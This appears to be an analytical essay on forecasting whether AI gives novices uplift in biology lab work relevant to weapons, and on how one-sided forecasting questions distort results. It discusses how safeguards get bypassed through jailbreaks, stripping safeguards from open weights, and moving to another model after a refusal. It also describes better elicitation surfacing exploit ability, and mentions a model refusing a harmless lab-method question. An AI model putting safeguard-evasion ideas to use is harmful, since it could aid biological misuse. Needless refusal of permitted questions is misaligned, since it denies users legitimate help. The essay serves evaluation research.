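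Chance probably doesn't explain why the trial found less uplift in the laboratory than Zhang's study found at the computer. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, the chance that four or fewer of the nine completers came from the group with models would have been only about 2%. The trial was too small to exclude a doubling, but large enough to show that the gain seen at the computer didn't fully carry over to the laboratory.

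*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, although the studies also differed in their participants and how they defined success. The results also don't divide neatly between digital and physical work. Models raised scores on a coding task about DNA fragments from 17% to 78% in Zhang's study, but choosing DNA fragments was one of the things they did badly in the trial, even though participants could do it entirely on a screen.

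A forecaster estimating the probability that AI helps novices carry out laboratory work should therefore give most weight to the trial. Zhang's study already provides a positive result for the broader claim that AI helps novices with at least one biology task relevant to weapons.

### Is the trial reassuring?

METR, in a post by a co-author of the trial, finds the result reassuring about mid-2025 models because it suggests that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. There is a good case for this reading, since the models had no classifiers restricting them, participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers had committed to a main outcome in advance. The result was also well below what forecasters had predicted. After seeing it, Parry and colleagues' respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused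 outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The opposing view is that the trial was too weak to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues themselves call it underpowered and warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. One reason is that the novices may not have used the models as effectively as possible. For example, two fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

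The researchers found no significant relationship between heavier use of the models and success at cell culture, but this null result also has a wide interval. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so skilled and frequent use could still have made a substantial difference. The transcripts leave a similar doubt, since Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to mistakes in the models' advice that newer models no longer make.

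Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the cloning, and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one project. This helped both groups, so it isn't obvious which way it biases the estimate of uplift. A model might add little where the laboratory is already set up, and more where someone has to plan and equip it. Or the extra obstacles of a real attempt might stop nearly everyone, with or without a model.

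Earlier null results had led to the same argument. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses two small studies in which people with language models were not significantly better at planning biological attacks than people with search engines. In one, experts with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored higher on all five measures of their plans, but none of the differences was significant. Pannu and colleagues concluded that such limited studies were neither definitive nor a guide to later models.

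Several small gains, each too uncertain to be significant, are what we would expect if models gave a modest benefit and the studies were too small to detect it. These studies and the trial therefore shouldn't simply be counted as three results against uplift. They are poor evidence for a large benefit, though, since a large benefit should have shown up clearly at least once.

Much of the disagreement about the trial is therefore about how large an effect must be to matter. A person worried that mid-2025 chatbots would turn a large share of novices into competent virologists has good reason to worry less. A person who thinks even a doubling from a low base would be dangerous has learned much less, and could reasonably ask for a bigger trial.

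If 6.6% of people succeed without models, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, more than four times as many as the 2025 trial had. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. It might be cheaper to give participants more time so that more of them finish. If success rates had been as high as the researchers expected, about 75 people in each group would have been enough.

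## Why does a null result lose force as models and methods change?

A larger trial would reduce the role of chance in the result, but it would still cover only the models its participants used and the ways they used them. The 2025 trial's result therefore becomes weaker evidence about 2027 if someone gets more out of the same models, finds a way past their safeguards, or releases a better model.

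How much each of these matters depends on the claim the null result is meant to support. A claim about a model "as deployed" covers the model as ordinary users access it, with the developer's safeguards in place. A claim about a model's weights covers anything a person could do with a full copy, including removing the safeguards and training it further. The broadest claim covers any AI available by the deadline.

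| Claim | Better elicitation | A way past the safeguards | A newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model, as deployed, gives no uplift | Threatens it | Threatens it | No effect |
| This model's weights give no uplift | Threatens it | No effect, if the testers had already removed the safeguards | No effect |
| No AI available by the deadline gives uplift | Threatens it | Threatens it | Threatens it |

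Suppose a forecaster accepts a null result today but sees a 10% chance that better elicitation will overturn it by the deadline, a 20% chance that a new jailbreak will, and a 40% chance that a newer model will. These figures are invented, and treating the three events as independent is a simplification. The null result then has a 90% chance of still holding at the deadline for the model's weights, a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) for the model as deployed, and a 43% chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6) for any available AI. The question in the running example is about "a language model" without naming one, so it covers any available AI.

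### The same model with better tools

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and the best performance someone could get from it. Nobody can observe the whole gap. If a later test gets better performance from the same model, it shows only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

The best-known case, from 2024, involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published. Some of the tests required a model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, where 1 is a full pass and partial solutions earn partial credit. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

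Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would crash it, without writing out any reasoning. They built a system, Naptime, that let a model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program's behaviour in a debugger. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt, and software checked each solution. They also reran the original prompt for comparison.

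| Test and model | Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Naptime | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

One attempt with Naptime did far better than twenty with the original prompt, so repeating the original test would have closed little of the gap. The original prompt also had no instruction to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts.

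Glazunov and Brand thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect real researchers' work. Every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of a real researcher's work is deciding where to look. Less than five months later, Willison (2024) reported that a successor to Naptime had found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, in time for the developers to fix it before release. The successor used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 with the original prompt, although Google may have updated the model in between.

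These results didn't measure uplift, but they showed that the first test was poor grounds for denying it. GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a buffer overflow all along, so an argument that it couldn't help attackers because it lacked that ability would have rested on a false premise.

Shortfalls in elicitation can also multiply. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine aspects of a test's set-up, such as the choice of tools and whether the model may reason before answering. If a test brings out 90% of what is possible on each aspect, and the losses are independent, it brings out 0.9⁹, or about 39%, overall. In practice, strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another, so the true loss may be smaller.

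In a trial with human participants, elicitation also depends on the participants. Some of the novices in the 2025 trial used the models in limited ways. According to METR, one problem that future trials have to solve is how novices can learn to get the most out of new models. Until someone solves it, a null result for novices could lose force merely because the public gets better at using chatbots.

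### A way past the safeguards

Safeguards that held up in developers' pre-release tests have later failed when other people tried something the testers hadn't thought of. A test lasts for days or months, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Novices may not need a new method. In Zhang's study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards.

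The developer of a hosted model can repair a safeguard after learning of a bypass, so a claim about the model as deployed can be false in March and true again in April. A question about such a claim should specify whether a temporary bypass counts. Safeguards also change under the same model name. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) complains that Claude's safeguards varied even within a single release. In one week, a Claude model refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

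There is some evidence that newer models resist jailbreaks better. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Susceptibility to jailbreaks had weakened but not disappeared. A forecaster might therefore expect a 2026 model's safeguards to last longer than a 2024 model's, but not indefinitely.

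Testers can avoid most of this problem by switching the safeguards off, as the 2025 trial did with its classifiers. If people gain nothing from a model without safeguards, they should also gain nothing when the safeguards are on. But a positive result with the safeguards off would not show whether the public version gives any uplift.

### When anyone can copy the model

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, train the model further or connect it to better tools. A claim that the model gives no uplift then has to cover what people can make from the weights, as well as the model as deployed. Barnett and Thiergart treat testers' failure as a guide to everyone else's because testers have an advantage over attackers, and testers lose that advantage when the weights are public.

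The developer of an open model can't withdraw it if the null result turns out to be wrong, and may never learn of the error. Someone who trains the model to be better at a dangerous task has no duty to publish the outcome, and a criminal has good reason not to. A year without reports of uplift is therefore weaker evidence of no uplift for an open model than for a hosted one, whose developer can at least check its own records for misuse.

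A null result is easier to check if the model has open weights, because researchers can rerun the test on exactly the same model years later with better methods. The developer of a hosted model may have retired it by then.

Some developers of open models make the narrower claim that releasing their model adds little to what people can already download. A newer and better open model would only strengthen this claim, because it would improve the alternatives. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) supports the claim for a code-writing model from Meta, which scored at or below other open models on tests of biological knowledge. But the model also scored roughly level with human experts on questions about virology and dangerous pathogens. The comparison does not show that open models as a group give no uplift over the internet alone, and the expert-level scores are a reason to doubt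 it.

Open models also limit how far one developer's safeguards can support the broadest claim. In a test described in the bede.im post, the writer and a colleague, an expert molecular biologist, put a harmless question about a laboratory method to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The colleague scored the answers from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% and the answer from Claude Opus 5 at 75%. One question scored by one judge is very weak evidence about which models are better at biology, but it does show that a user refused by one model may get a good answer from another.

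### A newer model

A claim about an older model mostly becomes less relevant when a newer one comes out. The newer model can't itself make the claim false, although someone might use that model to write better prompts or tools for the older one. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic in data from Vercel, which hosts software for web developers, goes to models less than two months old. Attackers may switch models more slowly or quickly than web developers do, but they have the same models to choose from.

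Findings about what models can't do go out of date especially quickly. Queen and Zou retested 50 findings and reported that, by September 2026, 44% had expired, which they define as newer models showing no more than a fifth of the original effect. Another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability, such as errors in counting letters, while findings about models' preferences and judgements lasted better. The 50 findings were not about uplift, and a finding may become widely cited because it exposes a striking weakness that developers then fix. Still, a finding that novices gained nothing from a model depends partly on the model's failures, so it has more in common with the findings that expired.

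The 2025 trial is a more direct case. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, published their reanalysis of it on 6 November 2026. They concentrated on a part of the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a screen: choosing the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials counted as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces that included the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong joining method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. The 12 who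 did were 41% of this group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The models made frequent errors in their conversations with participants, including recommending the wrong pieces and the wrong method. The figure of 27 records what participants used, not how often the models erred, since a participant could have ignored good advice or made a mistake unaided. By 2026, newer models gave more accurate advice on these points. They also handled badly written prompts much better, which matters because novices often don't know what information a model needs.

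By a rough calculation, about 13 more people would have completed the task if the 31 who used the wrong pieces or method had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate. The total would have been 25 of 77, or 32%, on one of the three core tasks. That is about 1.75 times the 18% rate in the internet-only group. The estimate may be too high, because people who choose correctly on screen may also be better at the practical work. It may be too low for 2026 models, which might also give better help with that work.

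Either way, this would be a forecast of uplift, not a demonstration. No novice used the 2026 models in that laboratory, so there was no comparison with a new internet-only group. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that future studies could find greater uplift. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* has the same limitation. In that study, models matched or outperformed experts on well-documented technical steps, had mixed results on work that required biological creativity, and could not carry out the whole process. These results are further evidence that the 2025 null result has lost force, but they can't replace a new trial.

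For the running example, the age of the 2025 result matters less than these improvements suggest. The question can resolve Yes only if a study is published before its deadline. METR thinks later trials could be quicker than the 2025 one without losing rigour, but a model released in autumn 2027 will almost certainly come too late to be tested in such a study. A forecaster can therefore become much more confident that uplift exists while raising the probability of a Yes only slightly.

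### Do gains from elicitation run out?

There is a limit to what any fixed model can do, however good the elicitation. Without that limit, testing would never justify much confidence. Testers sometimes see signs that they are approaching it. For example, scores may stop rising even as testers add attempts, time or computing power.

The Naptime report also describes a plateau of this kind, which reflected the limits of the prompt, although a tester could reasonably have taken it for the model's limit. In a harder set of tests, models had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Glazunov and Brand first improved crash detection and fixed an accidental flaw that had made some tests too easy. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.26 on one attempt and 0.32 on both ten and twenty. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.51 on ten attempts and 0.55 on twenty.

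Naptime's own settings weren't the best possible either. On the version of these tests that still had the accidental flaw, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the step limit instead raised it to 0.76. Testers who claim that scores have levelled off should therefore say what they increased and what they kept the same.

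Failures to find an ability count for much more when they are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and each team's method has a 50% chance of revealing it if it is there. One failure lowers the 30% to about 18%. Three failures with independent methods lower it to about 5%, but if the three teams copy the same flawed prompt, it stays near 18%. A failure also counts for more if the testers first show that their method brings out abilities the model is known to have.

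Elicitation may become less of a problem for newer models. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, with considerable uncertainty, that future models will depend less on special tools because developers will train them to carry out long tasks on their own. This fits the finding that 2026 models cope better with poor prompts. If the trend continues, a careful null result for a 2027 model should hold up better against later elicitation than one for a 2024 model did. The same trend makes a null result less likely, because an unskilled attacker would also be able to use more of the model's capabilities.

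### What a question should record

*Frontier Lag* examined more than 18,000 papers that tested language models and found that the details needed to interpret an old result are often missing. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, and of the papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. A question writer may therefore want to count only studies that report these details.

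The record should start with the exact version of the model, because a product name can cover several versions. The test date matters as well as the publication date. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that Queen and Zou's results would probably have been stale after months of peer review. A question that accepts only peer-reviewed studies will therefore tend to receive older null results. The record should also list the tools the model had and any extra training it received.

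Effort includes the number of attempts, the computing budget, and the users' time, skill and training. Safeguards need a fuller description than "on" or "off", because testers may remove an external filter but leave the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The 2025 trial, for instance, removed the classifiers, but removing them doesn't necessarily stop a model from refusing.

With these details, someone reading about the trial in 2027 can see that a new jailbreak is little reason to discount the result, while a much better model or a better way of training novices is a strong reason. A reader told only that "chatbots did not help novices" could not tell these cases apart.

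## How does one-sided resolution distort forecasts and track records?

Evidence can resolve a one-sided question as Yes at any time, but the question can resolve as No only when the deadline passes. Most of the resulting distortions follow from arithmetic, and researchers have also observed several in forecasting data.

### Five routes to Yes

The Manifold market *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is a good example. Its full title specifies people with a high-school education, and its deadline is the end of 2029. It resolves Yes if any one of five things happens by then:

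- The UK or US AI safety institute, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) or the International AI Safety Report explicitly states that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts to create CBRN threats.
- A peer-reviewed study that a government agency commissioned or co-wrote, or an official red-team exercise under a government contract, demonstrates the effect in people with a high-school education.
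- A peer-reviewed study in a prestigious venue shows extensive evidence that at least two models give non-experts uplift. A study in a lesser venue counts if someone replicates it well within two years.
- Investigators or courts conclude that AI materially enabled an attack, or a foiled attempt, by someone with no scientific or technical education beyond school.
- New AI regulations or export controls explicitly cite CBRN risks from non-experts as a justification.

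The criteria contain no conditions for a No, so a No means only that none of these reports appeared by the deadline. If a developer measured a large effect in 2028 and kept the result private, the market would still resolve No.

A Yes also doesn't always mean that someone measured uplift. Only the second and third routes require a study or an exercise. The fifth requires no uplift, because legislators can regulate as a precaution. Three of the routes refer to "non-experts", who could include university graduates, although the title is about people with a high-school education. The market's author has offered to revise the criteria, so traders also have to guess at future wording.

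Each added route raises the chance of a mistaken Yes. Suppose AI gives these people no significant uplift, but each route still has a 5% chance of triggering through a false positive, an overconfident statement or a precautionary law. The chance of a mistaken Yes is 5% with one route and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five independent routes. If the regulation route has a 30% chance instead, the total is 43%. The routes actually overlap, since a government study may lead to an official statement and then to a law. This overlap lowers the total, but never below the chance of the most likely route.

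Extra routes also catch real uplift that a single route would miss. If each route has a 20% chance of triggering when uplift exists, one route catches it 20% of the time and five catch it 67% of the time. This makes a No more informative. Someone who starts with a 60% belief in uplift should drop to 56% after a No with one route, and to 39% after a No with five. After a Yes, they should rise to 86% with one route and 82% with five, but only to 70% with five if the regulation route has a 30% chance of triggering without uplift. Adding routes can therefore improve a question if each one depends on uplift.

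### When silence counts as No

Resolving a question as No because no reports of the event can be found is reasonable when the event would be hard to miss. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions. They point out that everyone would hear about an American attack on Greenland. But their agents gave the wrong answer to a question about whether the US government would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because a lack of search results did not show that nothing had happened.

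Uplift falls between these cases. An official statement is easy to find, but a company's internal test may never become public. Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a market that runs to the end of 2026, accepts internal experiments as evidence. One trader doubted that a company would announce a positive result except in vague terms. The market's creator replied that a statement about "extensive capacity" to help would be too vague, but that a report of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably count. The same test result could therefore resolve the market either way, depending on how the company words its announcement.

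Metaculus annuls questions that have no clear way to resolve No, even if a qualifying event occurs. One such question was about whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have settled it as Yes, but confirming a No would have taken an absurd amount of research. If Metaculus didn't annul these questions, forecasters would learn that they either resolve Yes or go unscored, and the best forecast would be 100% whatever they believed.

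A question about uplift avoids this problem if its criteria require a No resolution when no qualifying report appears. Its forecasts can then be scored fairly, but they predict whether a report will appear rather than whether uplift exists.

### Four steps from uplift to a Yes

The earlier calculation for the running example treated testing and publication as one step and ignored false alarms. A fuller version keeps them apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some model would double novices' success at laboratory tasks. The forecaster also sees a 40% chance that researchers run an adequate trial in time, a 70% chance that the trial detects the effect if it exists, and an 80% chance that the researchers publish an acceptable report before the deadline. The chance of a true Yes is then

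0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.134, or about 13%

A trial might also report a doubling that isn't real. With a 5% false-positive rate, this adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.006, where the first 0.4 is the chance that there is no doubling. The total is about 14%.

| What happens by the deadline | Chance | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A trial finds a doubling and the report appears in time | 14% | Yes |
| A trial finds a doubling but no acceptable report appears in time | 4% | No |
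| A trial finds no doubling | 22% | No |
| Nobody runs an adequate trial | 60% | No |

An honest forecaster who thinks uplift is more likely than not must therefore report only 14%, which readers can easily mistake for reassurance.

The resolution is almost as easy to misread. A Yes should raise the forecaster's belief in uplift from 60% to 95%, but a No should lower it only to 54%, because about 70% of the ways to reach a No involve no adequate trial.

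With these chances of testing, detection and publication, even a forecaster who was certain of uplift would forecast only 22%. Readers can't infer the forecaster's belief in uplift from the forecast unless they know those chances. A reader who wrongly assumed that the forecaster saw an 80% chance of a trial would conclude from the 14% forecast that the forecaster put the probability of uplift at 26%.

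Similar failures have affected real questions about AI. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes milestones that AI seemed to miss because nobody had tried to reach them. In another case, a system had met the technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

A late report can have the same effect as a missing one. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examines a database of armed conflicts in which some events appear late. The delays bias real-time forecasting but hardly affect later research, because by then the records are nearly complete. But if a forecasting question requires publication by the deadline, a late report cannot correct its No resolution.

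### How funding moves the forecast

The forecast should change with the chance of testing, even if no model becomes more or less dangerous. If a funder commits to a trial and the chance of testing rises from 40% to 90%, the forecast should rise from 14% to 32%. If the funder withdraws and the chance drops to 10%, the forecast should fall to about 4%.

Strong evidence about uplift itself can change the forecast much less than the funding decision does. Suppose a new model leads the forecaster to raise the chance of uplift from 60% to 80%. If the chance of testing stays at 40%, the forecast should rise only from 14% to 18%.

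Funding for a trial can carry some information about uplift, since the funder may be acting on worrying private evidence. But the forecast would rise just as much if the funder paid for the trial because a grant budget had become available.

### Forecasts that should fall in quiet months

A one-sided question has less time left to resolve Yes with every day that passes. If the report is equally likely to appear on any day, given that it hasn't appeared yet, a forecast that starts at *p* should fall to

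1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

where *s* is the share of the question's life that remains. For a one-year question that starts at 30%, the chance of getting through the whole year without a report is 70%. The chance of getting through half a year is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. After six quiet months, the forecast should therefore be about 16%. With three months left it should be 9%, and with one month left 3%.

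A forecast can fall every day without being mistaken. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* compares such a forecast to a share price that drops for twenty days in a row, which should tempt someone to bet on a further fall. But each day also carries a small chance that the question resolves Yes and the forecast jumps to 100%. Over the first six months of this example, there is a 16% chance of that jump and an 84% chance that the forecast drifts down to 16%. The average is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.16, or about 30%, which matches the starting forecast. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* proves the general result for questions about whether an event will fail to happen. For those questions, the forecast should rise for as long as the event doesn't happen.

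Real forecasters don't always make this adjustment. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a question on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The consensus forecast did not fall as the passage of time implied it should. They doubt that this was a conscious choice. Forgetting to update would be enough to explain it. By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it.

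Assuming a constant rate is convenient but often wrong. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) uses this assumption to set a baseline for how prices on the prediction market Polymarket should decline before an event. A price that stays above the baseline may be a sign of inside information. But *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) found that a constant rate fits regulatory decisions badly, because announcements and formal decisions follow different timetables. The regulation route in the Manifold market would have the same problem.

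A constant rate also fits the running example poorly. A large laboratory trial takes many months, so its report is most likely to appear near a date that forecasters can partly predict. If a trial is due to report in November, the lack of a report in spring is no reason to lower the forecast. But the forecast should fall almost to zero well before the deadline if nobody has started recruiting participants by spring.

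The forecast on a question that resolves No should end up near zero, whatever path it takes. Meanwhile, the belief in uplift held by the forecaster in the running example would have fallen from 60% to 54%. A reader who watched only the forecast might think the danger had disappeared.

Question writers can show how the deadline affects the probability by listing the same question with several deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes a Polymarket question about when the United States would strike Iran, which had 63 deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike, the price was 0.20 for a strike by the end of February and 0.75 for one by the end of December. These prices imply a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that the strike would come by the end of February if it came that year.

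Manifold also lists several deadlines for its market on AI systems with significant CBRN risk, which resolves mainly on what developers report. The probabilities rise from 57% by the start of 2026 to 87% by the start of 2030. Readers can use them to distinguish doubt about whether a report will come from doubt about when, but can't separate the chance of a report from the chance of the danger itself.

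### A pull towards Yes

One-sided questions can also make a forecast too high, even when it is read only as the probability that a report will appear. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) attributes this to the timing of rewards. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so on a one-sided question, a forecaster who was right about a Yes may receive them early, while one who was right about a No must wait for the deadline. Anyone who prefers points sooner therefore has a reason to lean towards Yes.

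In Hoga and Lehmann's simplest model, a question can resolve at an early date or a late one. A forecaster who believes the chance of a Yes is *p* gets the best expected Brier score, after allowing for impatience, by reporting

(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

where *e* is the chance of an early Yes and *r* is the extra value the forecaster places on an early score. If *p* is 14%, *e* is 10% and *r* is 20%, the best report is about 16%. The incentive is mathematical, but whether forecasters respond to it is a matter for data.

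Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions that had a fixed date with 798 that could resolve early only as Yes. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the one-sided ones. The gap remained after the researchers compared each of 202 forecasters' results across the two types of question and adjusted for differences in topic. They estimate that events with a true chance of 70% received an average forecast of 79% on one-sided questions.

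The excess is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Hoga and Lehmann argue that impatience explains it better than a simple bias towards expecting events, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions worded the other way round. But forecasters who don't adjust as time passes without the event would also give forecasts that are too high for "Will it happen?" and too low for "Will it fail to happen?"

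Other studies have found forecasts that lean towards Yes, though not only on one-sided questions. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports a significant bias towards Yes on Metaculus and PredictionBook. In *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), among markets that were not about their creators' own goals, those priced at 50% in their first week resolved Yes between 41% and 43% of the time, while those priced at 50% a day before closing resolved Yes 50% of the time. A default opening price of 50% may have caused part of the early overpricing.

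AI forecasters show the same tendency. In Bosse and colleagues' set of 1,499 questions, 29% resolved Yes, while the tested models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, which is a useful warning for anyone forecasting a newly announced government trial.

The pull towards Yes partly offsets the low probability an honest forecaster must report when testing is unlikely. But the two effects are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

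### Early results are all Yes

Suppose a platform opens 100 one-sided questions on the same day. Each lasts two years and has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over that time. After one year, about 10 have resolved, all as Yes. The other 90 or so are still open, because none can resolve No before the two years are up.

Every question resolved by then would have resolved Yes, despite forecasts of 20%, so even a perfect forecaster would seem to have badly underestimated the danger. The forecaster's average Brier score on those questions would be 0.64. At the end of the second year, with about 20 questions resolved Yes and 80 resolved No, the average would be 0.16.

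An alarmist who gave every question a 90% chance would show the opposite pattern, with an excellent average score of 0.01 after one year and a terrible 0.65 after two. Anyone who decided which forecaster to trust after one year would therefore choose the wrong one.

Dillon's review of 41 Metaculus questions about the dates of AI developments shows how resolved questions alone can mislead. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters had expected, which by itself suggests that AI was advancing faster than predicted. Because of the selection effect, Dillon also checked the unresolved questions. Forecasters had given five of the 41 developments at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the review, and only two of those five had happened. The full set suggested, if anything, that forecasters had expected progress too soon, although the numbers are small.

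Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect in a larger set of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Of these, 35 were scheduled to end after the day Lehmann collected the data. Including those 35 questions, only 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. In a simulation, the same selection made a perfect forecaster's forecasts seem too low.

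Lehmann's remedy is to count only questions whose scheduled end date has passed. A question scheduled to end in 2029 that resolves Yes in 2026 is left out until 2029, when questions that opened at the same time and resolved No can also be counted. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for this bias. Hoga and Lehmann applied the end-date filter, so early resolutions can't explain the excess they found. Without the filter, some of that excess would have been hidden, because counting early Yes resolutions makes forecasts look too low.

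### Testing forecasters on past questions

The same selection also distorts backtesting, in which researchers test AI forecasting systems on questions that have already resolved. The system receives only information from before some past date and forecasts what happened next, so researchers don't have to wait months for new answers.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet be sure of a no. Similarly, if a test in 2026 includes the Manifold market on uplift as a resolved question, a system that knows the date of the test can infer that the market resolved Yes without knowing anything about biology or AI.

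Paleka and colleagues call this "logical leakage" and found it in published test sets. In one, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so their answers could be deduced this way. In another, at least 10% had.

Those shares are large enough to affect comparisons between models. In Bosse and colleagues' tests, the best model had a Brier score of 0.134 and another had 0.149. If the weaker model could deduce the answers to 10% of the questions, and its score on those questions fell from the average of 0.149 to zero, its overall score would improve by about 0.015, enough to erase the gap. Bosse and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions that all had to end by 31 December 2025 and resolving them in January 2026.

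Paleka and colleagues show that systems could have used this shortcut, but they don't claim that any did. They also note that a comparison between systems may still be valid if all of them benefit equally. They propose using only questions for which researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test, which amounts to the same filter as Lehmann's.

Writing questions from news articles after the events creates a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, with no access to news, on questions from one such set. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, apparently by picking up patterns in the wording. A set of uplift questions written from news coverage would probably include many reported dangers and few trials that found no uplift, so a forecasting system would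 score better by predicting danger.

### The case for one-sided questions

One-sided questions cost little to run because a platform can keep dozens of them open without paying for an experiment. Careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question in Bosse and colleagues' study, even with AI assistance, while the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

One-sided questions can also be clear. Two people who disagree about whether AI helps novices can still agree on whether a named institute has published a particular statement. The Manifold market is less clear because it uses terms such as "extensive evidence" and "high-quality replication", but a writer could replace those with definite requirements.

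One-sided questions are well suited to early warning. A government preparing for a dangerous result wants to hear about it as soon as someone reports it, and doesn't need the question to establish that there is no danger in the meantime. The probability of a report is also useful because a report triggers new safeguards, laws and public alarm, so 14% may be exactly the right number for someone planning a response to the next trial.

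All of this depends on people reading the forecast as a forecast of a report. A question's wording can help, as in Metaculus' *Date that Google reports an AI reached CBRN uplift level 1* (2025), which names the company and the report in its title. Its only forecaster expected the report after June 2036, if at all. Few readers would take that to mean Google's models will be harmless until then, since Google could change its safety levels or stop publishing them.

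A companion question that asks whether any adequate trial will appear by the deadline, whatever it finds, can also help. In the running example, the chance of this is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, assuming that null results are as likely to be published as positive ones. If a platform showed this figure next to the 14%, readers could divide 14 by 32 and see that forecasters expect about 44% of such trials to find a doubling.

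## What happens when "we cannot rule it out" counts as Yes?

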